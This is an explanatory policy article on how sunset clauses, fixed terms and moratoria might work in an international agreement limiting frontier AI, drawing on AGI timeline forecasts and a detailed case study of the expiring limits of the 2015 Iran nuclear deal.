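# Sunset clauses and fixed-term restraint on frontier AI when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

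## What an expiry date does in an agreement of restraint

In an international agreement to limit frontier AI, governments would promise not to develop the most capable AI systems for a set period. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have drafted several. A government that joined would expect something in return, such as continued trade with the states that lead in AI, shared use of existing systems, and some assurance that its rivals were holding back too. It would also have to agree to the number of years the limits would last. Arms control negotiators have faced this question before, notably in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose main limits had expiry dates. The choice is harder for AI because nobody knows when the danger that justifies the limits would arrive.

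Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the training runs that would produce better ones. Capability is hard to define in a legal text, so a treaty would probably limit an input to training instead. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap slows progress but does not stop it, because better data and algorithms continue to make models trained under the cap more capable.

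Most proposals focus on the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do the range of cognitive work that people can do. Forecasters' definitions differ in important ways, discussed below. The arrival date is the unknown date on which someone would build AGI if no agreement restrained its development.

### Terms for the length of restraint

Suppose a group of states caps the size of training runs from January 1, 2027. A sunset clause ends an obligation on a stated date unless the parties act to keep it. Under such a clause, the cap might lapse on December 31, 2031 unless the states vote to extend it. A fixed term is a period of restraint whose length the parties set in advance, in this case five years.

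After a pause, development resumes by default, as when companies halt their largest training runs for six months and restart them in the seventh. A moratorium continues until the parties decide to lift it, as when a cap stays in place until the signatories vote to raise it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, draws this distinction in an interview with Wiblin (2026) and prefers the moratorium. The two differ in their renewal default, which is what happens at the end of a term if the parties agree on nothing. If a review conference deadlocks in December 2031, the big training runs begin in January under a pause but not under a moratorium. A fixed term is compatible with either default, so a proposal for "five years" is incomplete unless it specifies what happens in a deadlock.

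Finke adds the idea of a relaxation condition, a stated test that loosens or ends the restraint once it is met. For example, a rule might raise the ceiling when a panel of experts agrees that methods for controlling more capable systems work.

A breakout is a move from restrained activity to the forbidden capability, openly or in secret, and breakout time is how long the move takes from the decision to the capability. A state that owned enough chips but had nowhere to run them would first have to build a data center, so its breakout time would be the construction period plus the training run. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at around four months and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale at twelve months. The response window is the time a complying party has to respond before the other side's gain is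 decisive.

Waiting out an agreement means complying for the whole term, receiving its benefits, and resuming the restricted activity when the term ends. For example, a state could stay under a cap on training runs through the end of 2031 and start a run above the cap the next day. A staged breakout adds lawful preparation during the term. The same state might spend 2030 and 2031 buying chips, securing electricity and hiring engineers, none of which the cap forbids, and so finish its run months before a state that had made no such preparations. Neither course breaks the agreement, so inspectors who look only for violations would miss both.

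### How a treaty obligation ends

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the default rules for ending a treaty. Under these rules, an obligation of restraint could end through expiry, consent, withdrawal, a fundamental change of circumstances, or a serious breach by another party.

Expiry is the simplest way for a treaty to end. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to end as its own text provides, so a sunset clause takes effect on its date without anyone having to act. Under Article 70, the parties then no longer have to perform the treaty, but legal situations created by carrying it out remain in place. Unless the text provides otherwise, the end of the treaty gives no one a claim to chips that a state lawfully bought while the limits applied.

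The same Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty at any time by unanimous consent, after consultation, so a moratorium with no end date is not legally perpetual. But if it also has no exit clause, every signatory can veto ending it, and a single government that benefits from the restraint could keep the others bound after they had all concluded that the danger had passed.

Withdrawal lets one state leave while the treaty continues for the rest. Most governments would want that right in writing, because under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state withdrawing on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Some arms treaties require more than notice. According to Finke, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the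 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required a withdrawing state to disclose the extraordinary events that led it to leave. Withdrawals under such clauses can still be disputed. North Korea, for example, announced that it was leaving the NPT, but the UN does not accept its exit as valid.

Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawing from an AI agreement. If a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leading signatories and began to build, the signatories would need to withdraw in time to stay ahead, and four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center. Finke puts this notice period on the short side, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Under a thirty-year treaty with a four-month exit clause, a government determined to leave is bound for only four months at a time, and the thirty years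 indicate how long governments are expected to stay. Comparing proposed terms therefore requires reading the exit clauses as well as the dates.

Changed circumstances are a narrow last resort. Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state that relies on the article must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. Finke thinks the most likely trigger would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have. This may not meet the legal test, because negotiators of an AI treaty would surely discuss outsiders who might catch up, and so would have foreseen the danger. The arrival of AGI would be an even weaker ground, since the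 whole agreement would rest on the expectation that it might come.

Expiry is the only one of these routes that requires no vote, notice or reasons. A government unsure of what it will want in the 2030s has good reason to like that. The drawback is that every other government, and every company with an interest in the outcome, can plan around the same date.

A treaty could instead end when it succeeds, with the limits lapsing once AI is safe to develop, but there are few precedents for this. Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that sets specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

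### When forecasters expect AGI

Drafters could avoid guessing at a year by writing "until AGI", but the parties would then have to agree on when AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when pressed on whether this was a formal declaration. AGI had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and according to Siegler the two firms could never agree on what the term meant. States with armies and rival industries would be unlikely to find agreement easier.

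Forecasts among people who place AGI in the future differ partly because they are forecasting different things. Shane Legg, a Google DeepMind co-founder who helped popularize the term, forecasts "minimal AGI", which he defined in the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025) as an AI agent that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. He would test a system on many such tasks, then give a team a month or two to look for any ordinary cognitive task it still fails. This is a modest bar, and Legg said that reaching it need not revolutionize the world, because a typical person lacks the abilities of someone like Einstein. In the interview, published in December 2025, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and guessed that it was about two years away, around the end of 2027.

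Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sets a higher bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed, as one test, training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, which would be late 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

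Legg's window for AGI is later than Hassabis's when the two are compared on similar definitions, although Legg's forecast looks bolder at first. Legg's scale includes a stage called full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and so resembles what Hassabis means by AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports Legg's estimate that full AGI will arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from the end of 2027, that is about 2030 to 2033.

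Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. By transformative AI he means systems capable of taking over the world, at a time when science and technology are advancing twice as fast as before. He places this "somewhere towards superintelligence", well past Legg's minimal stage. The decade between Legg's date and Ord's is therefore partly due to their forecasting different things, but they also disagree about timing, since Ord thinks that AGI itself could easily be more than ten years off. Ord's milestone may be the most useful of the three for a treaty, because it describes the danger directly. Legg's describes a level of skill, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI against the abilities of well-educated individuals. Both leave out economic effects.

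Better definitions would not remove the spread. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg among its authors, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) show how quickly small uncertainties grow. They estimate the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. But they also cite work that puts the gain from algorithms at a factor of about 6 a year. That figure doubles the product, so after five years the two projections differ by a factor of 32. How much capability the extra compute would add is a further uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such conditions a mean or median "may not be very informative for decision-making". Ord, for example, has a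 median twelve years away but cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months.

Individual forecasters also change their estimates. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, Hassabis said in June 2026 that AGI was three to five years away, with an error of no more than a year. Four months later, the latest date in his range was about twenty months earlier. The recent record favors revisions toward earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders on the whole slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months of progress is thin evidence about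 the late 2030s, but decent evidence against a treaty that relies on AGI being far away.

### A term of years and an unknown date

A fixed term can be too short or too long. The five-year cap that begins in 2027 would last through Hassabis's window but lapse six years before Ord's median, so it might restrain only systems that were never the danger. A thirty-year cap would cover both dates, but if researchers learned by 2035 how to build such systems safely, it would deny people two more decades of the medicines and growth that AI might bring. Advocates of a fixed term would set a number of years and have the parties decide again when it ends. Advocates of a moratorium, including Ord, would set no end date and keep the restraint until there is a compelling case for lifting it. Advocates of a short pause would wait to begin it until dangerous systems are close.

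## The expiring limits of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Iran and six world powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA, in Vienna on July 14, 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and wider inspections, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions in return. Most of the limits were set to expire after 5 to 25 years. The negotiators based the main limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning that uranium into a working weapon would take additional time.

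### How enrichment determines breakout time

Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while nuclear weapons typically use uranium at about 90%. Enrichment raises that share. A plant converts the uranium to a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how far the operators enrich the uranium.

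The more centrifuges Iran ran, the faster it could produce material for a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running in October 2015 would have needed 6.8 months to produce enough. The 6,104 that Iran could keep installed under the deal would have needed 10 months, and the 5,060 that it could use for enrichment would have needed a year. In all three cases, the number of machines multiplied by the time comes to about 5,100 machine-years. These figures are for the IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge. A centrifuge five times as productive would do the work of five IR-1s.

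The enrichment level matters because most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms. Going from there to 90% means removing only about 180 more. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, a plant has done about two-thirds of the work for a bomb when its uranium reaches 3.67%, and about nine-tenths at 20%.

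A stockpile of enriched uranium therefore represents enrichment work already done. A state with enough uranium enriched to 3.67% has only a third of the work left, and could produce the weapons-grade uranium for a bomb about three times as fast as a state starting from natural uranium. The deal capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kilograms of uranium, less than a third of the 3.67% uranium needed for one bomb.

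US officials said that the deal raised breakout time from two or three months to at least twelve, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's nuclear deal starts to end after 10 years, not 15 years*. A third of the 6.8 months above is a little over two months, so the two starting estimates are compatible if the officials counted the uranium that Iran had already enriched and the Wisconsin Project did not. If so, shrinking the stockpile lengthened breakout time more than switching off centrifuges did.

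### The schedule of limits

The deal's time limits counted from two different dates. The Security Council's restrictions counted from Adoption Day, October 18, 2015, which came 90 days after the Council endorsed the deal. Iran's nuclear limits mostly counted from Implementation Day, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verified that Iran had taken the required first steps. That was January 16, 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. A limit of "ten years" could therefore end in October 2025 or in January 2026. The table draws on the text of the deal in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015) and on the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015).

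| Length | Date | What ends or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | October 18, 2020 | UN restrictions on selling major conventional arms to Iran and on buying arms from it |
| 8 years | October 18, 2023 | UN restrictions on missile technology, and asset freezes on listed people and companies |
| 8 years | January 2024 | Iran may begin making advanced IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges, without rotors |
| 10 years | October 18, 2025 | Resolution 2231 itself, including the Council's control over Iran's nuclear purchases |
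| 10 years | January 2026 | Cap of 5,060 operating IR-1 centrifuges; limits on the types of centrifuge used in research with uranium |
| 15 years | January 2031 | Enrichment cap of 3.67%; stockpile cap of 300 kg; ban on enrichment at the underground Fordow site; ban on reprocessing spent fuel |
| 20 years | January 2036 | IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows |
| 25 years | January 2041 | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
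| No end date | None | Pledge never to seek nuclear weapons; ban on specified weapon-design work; removal of the Arak reactor's spent fuel |

The arms and missile restrictions would each end on a set date, or earlier if the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. This relaxation condition could only shorten the restrictions, so the missile restrictions would end in October 2023 even if the IAEA still had doubts. Iran's own caps on centrifuges, enrichment and stockpile had no such condition and ran for fixed numbers of years.

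Some monitoring was to outlast the limits on production. Inspectors would track ore for ten years after the stockpile cap ended, making it harder for Iran to supply a hidden plant. They would also have wider rights of access under the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But Iran agreed to apply the protocol only provisionally at first. Under *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan as published by the EU's diplomatic service, Iran was to seek ratification on "Transition Day", no later than October 18, 2023. Iran's parliament would then decide whether to make these rights permanent.

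The obligations without end dates mainly concerned weapons themselves. For example, Iran agreed not to run computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices or to develop explosively driven neutron sources. Iran promised to abstain from reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, for only 15 years. It added that it did "not intend to thereafter" either, but it did not commit to this.

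### Planned growth after year ten

In the preface to the deal, the parties agreed that the initial limits would give way to "a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" toward a commercial enrichment program. They did not expect Iran's program to remain unchanged until 2031 and then expand suddenly. Once the deal had been fully carried out, they would treat Iran like any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

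The deal let Iran prepare to expand enrichment while the centrifuge cap was still in force. From the end of year eight, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year without rotors, the spinning parts that separate uranium isotopes. Six months later, it could also begin testing up to 30 machines of each type. By the end of year ten, it could have as many as 800 incomplete machines in storage under IAEA monitoring, and after that it could build complete ones at the same annual rate. These steps would have shortened the time Iran needed to expand once the cap lapsed. They resembled the steps of a staged breakout, but the other parties had agreed to them and they would also have served a civilian program.

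The deal referred to a long-term enrichment plan that Iran would give to the IAEA, but the parties did not publish it. The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016. *AP Obtains Iran's Long-Term Enrichment Plan* (Jahn, 2016) reports that Iran intended to replace its 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, which it was to begin phasing out after ten years, with 2,500 to 3,500 advanced centrifuges installed between years 11 and 13. Each would be five times as efficient as the machines then in use, so the smaller fleet would have about 2.5 to 3.5 times the output of the IR-1s.

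The plan did not breach the deal. CBS News reported that a US official had told the AP that Washington and the other five powers had "closely reviewed" the plan, and that it was confidential because all such submissions to the IAEA are. The plan also constrained Iran, which had promised in the deal to abide by it, and the IAEA checked every year that it did. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, whose analysts had seen the plan, called it an integral part of the deal's limits and argued that it should not be secret. Until the leak, outsiders could see from the published text when the centrifuge cap would end, but not how fast Iran meant to expand its enrichment capacity afterward.

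The plan gave no figures after year 13. Jahn (2016), in *Document Shows Less Limits on Iran Nuke Work*, reports that US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told the AP that Iran would then be free to install any number of advanced centrifuges. For the last two years of the 15-year term, the caps on stockpile and enrichment level would have been the main remaining limits on production.

### How far breakout time would have fallen

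Estimates of breakout time after year ten ranged from about six months to a few weeks. According to Courthouse News, the AP reasoned that if advanced centrifuges doubled the rate of enrichment, breakout time would fall from twelve months to six, and that a greater gain would shorten it further. The Institute for Science and International Security used the plan and data on the centrifuges to estimate four months at year 13. In August 2015, before it had seen the plan, it had estimated six months.

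The Institute's figure of four months is consistent with a rough calculation. If the 5,060 IR-1s would take twelve months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, 2,500 machines that are five times as efficient would take about five months, and 3,500 would take about three and a half.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, gave a much lower figure in *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, which said that Iran's breakout time would shrink to "a few weeks or less" under the plan. Breaking out that quickly would be hard with 3,500 machines and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%. It would be realistic after year 15, when Iran could hold a large stockpile and so would have only the last third of the enrichment work to do. A breakout time of four months would then shrink to about six weeks, or less if Iran had added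 machines since year 13.

The Obama administration disputed that breakout time would halve as soon as the first decade ended. State Department spokesman Mark Toner said that it "does not go off a cliff" and would not fall to six months by year 11. The official quoted by CBS News attributed the gradual decline largely to the stockpile cap. That explanation is incomplete, because the twelve-month estimate for the first decade already assumed the same cap. The cap could prevent a steeper fall but could not offset faster machines, so a gradual decline would have depended on Iran installing those machines gradually.

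Toner's statement does not contradict the Institute's estimate, because Toner was speaking about year 11 and the Institute about year 13. Moniz said the administration had made clear that it was "focused on 10 years" for the minimum of a full year of warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*. He did not claim that this minimum would last for the whole deal. Toner described what would follow those 10 years as "measured, incremental growth" and said he was confident that inspectors would detect a move toward a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*. Inspectors could still have detected such a move, but other governments would have had less time to respond.

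### How the limits ended, 2018 to 2025

The main limits did not last long enough for any of this to happen. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored US sanctions. The deal had no withdrawal clause or notice period, and its text described the parties' measures as "voluntary". Iran was complying when the United States withdrew, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

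Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile cap and the 3.67% enrichment cap, three and a half years into their 15-year terms. In January 2020 it announced it would no longer observe the limit on centrifuges. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February, and began enriching to 60% in April. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

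The UN's arms restrictions, by contrast, ended on schedule. The United States tried to extend them, but the Security Council voted down its draft resolution on August 14, 2020, as Iran Watch's *U.N. Ban on Iran Arms Transfers and Sanctions Snapback* records. The United States then tried to restore all the earlier UN sanctions, but most Council members refused to recognize its right to do so after it had left the deal. The arms restrictions lapsed that October, and the missile restrictions lapsed in October 2023. Both expired by default, so a government that wanted to keep them needed votes it did not have.

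The procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback, had the opposite default. Under Resolution 2231, any state still participating in the deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it considered significant non-performance. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

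But the snapback procedure was due to expire with the resolution on October 18, 2025. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. According to the Arms Control Association, the strikes halted enrichment to near weapons-grade levels, but key materials and technologies survived. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on August 28, just over seven weeks before it would have expired. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The Security Council passed no resolution to continue the relief, so the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of September 27.

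Iran, Russia and China rejected this as legally invalid. They argued that the three European states had failed to follow the deal's dispute procedure and had not kept their own commitments. Whether Resolution 2231 expired depends on who is right. All its provisions were to end ten years after Adoption Day, when the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear program (paragraph 8), unless the old sanctions had returned (paragraph 9). Although the sunset clause had an exact date, the parties therefore disagree about whether it took effect. Iran, Russia and China regard October 18, 2025 as the day the UN restrictions ended for good, while the European states and the United States regard the restored sanctions as still in force.

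### An expiry that never came

The cap on centrifuges would have been the first of the main nuclear limits to expire, in January 2026. But by then Iran had ignored it for years and bombing had halted its enrichment, so nobody learned what Iran would have done if the deal had still been working. It might have installed the 2,500 to 3,500 centrifuges in its plan and stayed within the remaining caps, or used them to make weapons-grade uranium. Its earlier compliance is consistent with either, because a government waiting for the limits to expire would also have obeyed them in 2017.

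The withdrawal and the disputes that followed are much better evidence about how agreements can fail before they expire than about whether an expiry date encourages breakout. Iran's breaches after 2019 responded to renewed sanctions, after one of the deal's main parties had left.

### The length of a halt in the 2026 talks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear program. The war killed thousands of people, and Iran almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. In mid-June, the two sides concluded the Islamabad memorandum of understanding, which was meant to halt the war, reopen the strait and allow 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. US officials who read from a draft said the memorandum required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium and would waive US sanctions without permanently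 ending them (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). A first round of high-level talks in Switzerland ended on June 22 (Reuters, *US and Iran conclude high-level talks in Switzerland, mediators say*, 2026).

Duration was again an issue in the talks between the US and Iran. US officials argued that the terms under discussion would stop Iran's program for "15 years or so" (Sanger, 2026, *U.S. and Iran Zero In on Four Nuclear Issues in Talks*). Trump told *The New York Times* that he could accept 15 years, while other proposals went as high as 20 (Poladova, 2026, *Iran may continue low-level uranium enrichment, Trump says*). He also wanted Iran permanently restricted to low-level enrichment with no military use, which would combine a fixed term with a restriction that has no end date. In the 2015 deal, even the cap on enrichment level would have ended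 after 15 years.

A 15-year term beginning in 2026 would run until 2041, ten years after the 2015 deal's caps on enrichment and stockpile were due to expire. A complete halt would also be much stricter than the 2015 deal, which allowed Iran to keep 5,060 centrifuges enriching throughout the first decade. Reports differed on whether the proposals would halt enrichment or only limit it.

These figures came from the American side. Iranian media accounts of the terms stressed that Iran would insist on its right to enrich, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran says deal with US closer than ever as Trump lashes out* (2026). A senior White House official claimed that Iran had agreed to dismantle its nuclear program. The two governments described what Iran would give up so differently that agreeing on a number of years would have settled little.

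The interim agreement collapsed soon after the two sides reached it, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). In early November Trump threatened to return to full-scale war, and Washington wanted nuclear concessions at the start of any deal instead of in later talks. Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, a senior Iranian official said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

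A plan from Qatar and Pakistan would reportedly restore the 2015 enrichment cap of 3.67%. This claim is less certain than the others because it comes from *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed what unnamed sources told the broadcaster Al Arabiya.

Iran's existing uranium could matter more than how long a halt lasts. Al-Monitor reports that Iran has 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched further. On November 11 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting the uranium inside Iran would also remove the danger. If Iran did neither, it could come out of a halt of 15 or 20 years with most of the enrichment work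 for those weapons already done.

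## The dispute over the Iran deal's expiry dates

Critics of the 2015 deal argued that Iran could come within weeks of a nuclear weapon without breaking the rules. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu made this case to the US Congress in March 2015, four months before the parties finished the text. He warned that Iran might cheat, but saw a greater danger that it "could get to the bomb by keeping the deal", according to The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu Speech* (2015).

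The argument is that Iran gets its main benefit, sanctions relief, near the start, while the limits on its program end on publicly known dates. Iran loses little by waiting for those dates, because it can trade and improve its centrifuges in the meantime. On this view, complying leaves Iran with a large, legal enrichment program that could quickly produce the uranium for a bomb. The deal's defenders disputed most of these claims. They also argued that Iran would not have signed a longer deal, and that the years gained were worth having.

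### Benefits at the start

Trump complained in October 2017 that "all of the money was paid up front" instead of at the end, once Iran had shown that it played by the rules (The Iran Primer's *Trump Speech on Iran*). *A Flawed Deal*, a report by the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, described the problem as asymmetry, since the deal lifted sanctions permanently but limited enrichment only temporarily.

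The sanctions relief was not permanent at first. The United States only suspended its sanctions, and it did not have to seek their repeal until eight years after the deal's adoption. Obama also stressed that sanctions could snap back if Iran broke the deal. Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies replied that Iran had its own "nuclear snapback" because it could threaten to restart its program whenever sanctions returned, which would make other governments reluctant to restore them.

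Snapback, however, does not answer the critics' main worry. It penalizes a breach, and their argument concerns an Iran that commits none.

### What ended and what did not

Netanyahu told Congress that virtually all the restrictions would expire in about a decade. In September 2017 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson said one could "almost set the countdown clock" to the day Iran resumed its nuclear weapons programs. In an Arms Control Association article, *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*, Davenport (2017) called this misleading because the deal had no single sunset. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, made the same point. He also faulted critics for calling the deal bad while complaining that it was too short.

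Both writers listed obligations with no end date. The deal permanently banned Iran from specified work on weapon design and required it to tell inspectors about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. Lewis added that Iran would remain bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids it to make nuclear weapons. He also counted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol as permanent, but Davenport wrote only that they "may be", because Iran had not yet ratified the protocol.

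The defenders were right about the text, but a critic could accept their reading and still object. The permanent provisions covered weapons work and inspections, and none limited how much uranium Iran could enrich after 2031. Netanyahu had told Congress that inspectors "document violations; they don't stop them", citing North Korea, which expelled its inspectors and had a bomb within a few years. An inspector's warning is useful only if other governments have time to act on it, and they would have roughly the breakout time.

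### The cost of waiting

Dubowitz told a House committee in July 2015 that the deal gave Iran a "patient path to a nuclear weapon" (FDD, *Implications of a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, 2015). He said in later testimony (FDD, 2017) that Iran "does not need to cheat" to reach the threshold of a weapon. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a section-by-section reading of the text, said that Iran could build advanced centrifuges from year eight, without rotors until the initial limits ended, and that these would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as those limits ended.

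Iran did give something up by waiting. Lewis noted that before the deal it had nearly 20,000 centrifuges and could have produced enough uranium for a weapon within weeks. Its government would have given up a lot by complying if it wanted a bomb soon, but little if it was content to have the option in the 2030s.

Tighter limits on research would have left Iran with less to gain from waiting for the deal to expire. In April 2015, when the parties had agreed only on a framework, the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg urged negotiators to focus on these limits so that Iran would not "emerge from the back end of this deal" with much better centrifuges (KCUR, *Obama's Remarks On Nuclear Deal Provide Fuel For Critics*, 2015). The final deal restricted research on advanced centrifuges but allowed it to continue.

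### A large program within the law

In *Trump's Cynical Gambit on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018), the Arms Control Association disputed that a short breakout time would be a sign of a weapons program. It said that Iran's breakout time would fall if the country began making fuel for its power reactor at Bushehr, but that the NPT would permit the work.

Netanyahu saw the legality of Iran's expansion as part of the danger. He said that Iran's supreme leader planned to have 190,000 centrifuges, with full international legitimacy, and that they could produce the fuel for an entire arsenal within weeks of a decision to build one. His arithmetic is sound, because if 5,060 first-generation machines need a year to enrich the uranium for one bomb, 190,000 need about ten days, or three to four days if they start with reactor-grade uranium. But the fleet in Iran's confidential plan, which ran to year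 13, would have had less than a tenth of that capacity.

The critics also argued that a large program could do harm even if Iran never built a bomb. Netanyahu expected Iran's neighbors to seek nuclear weapons in response, and Trump predicted the same when he left the deal.

### Obama's remark about years 13 to 15

The critics' favorite quotation came from Obama. He told NPR in April 2015 that a "more relevant fear" than leftover uranium was that Iran would have advanced centrifuges in years 13, 14 and 15, by which point "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015)).

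He went on to defend the deal on this point. Breakout time was then only two to three months, he said, and the deal would keep it at a year or more for well over a decade. If Iran had not changed by the end, a future president would have all the options he had in 2015 and would know much more about Iran's program.

Republicans, including House Speaker John Boehner, cited the remark as proof that the deal was weak. A State Department spokeswoman, asked about the remark in April, declined to give a breakout time for years 13 to 15. The opening statement at a July hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2015) quoted the words about those years as a flat prediction, omitting the word "fear" and the comparison with the existing breakout time of two to three months. NPR returned to the subject in August, in a report carried by Alabama Public Radio (2015) that set the remark beside Obama's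 argument that the deal bought time.

The shortened quotation was unfair to Obama's argument, but he did expect short breakout times. He was also imprecise, claiming a year's warning for "13, 14, 15 years" while expecting it to fall "almost down to zero" in those same years. That prediction was too pessimistic for year 13, for which the Institute for Science and International Security later estimated a breakout time of about four months.

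Much of the dispute is about whether a future president would have had the same options. Dubowitz argued in a debate in Brown Political Review's *Head to Head* that he would not, because foreign investment would by then have strengthened Iran's economy and made allies unwilling to restore sanctions, and a larger, better-protected program would be harder to bomb. The Institute's president, David Albright (2015), warned senators that the world could be less secure after the limits ended than before they began. If they were right, the deal delayed the confrontation but also made it harder to win. Obama's case then depended on the better intelligence from inspections making up for this.

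### Whether Iran would have signed a longer deal

Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, asked why a one-year breakout time would stop mattering after 10 to 15 years if it was so important in 2015 (Rademaker, in *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*). The deal's defenders did not have to claim that it would, because they argued that Iran would not have agreed to more.

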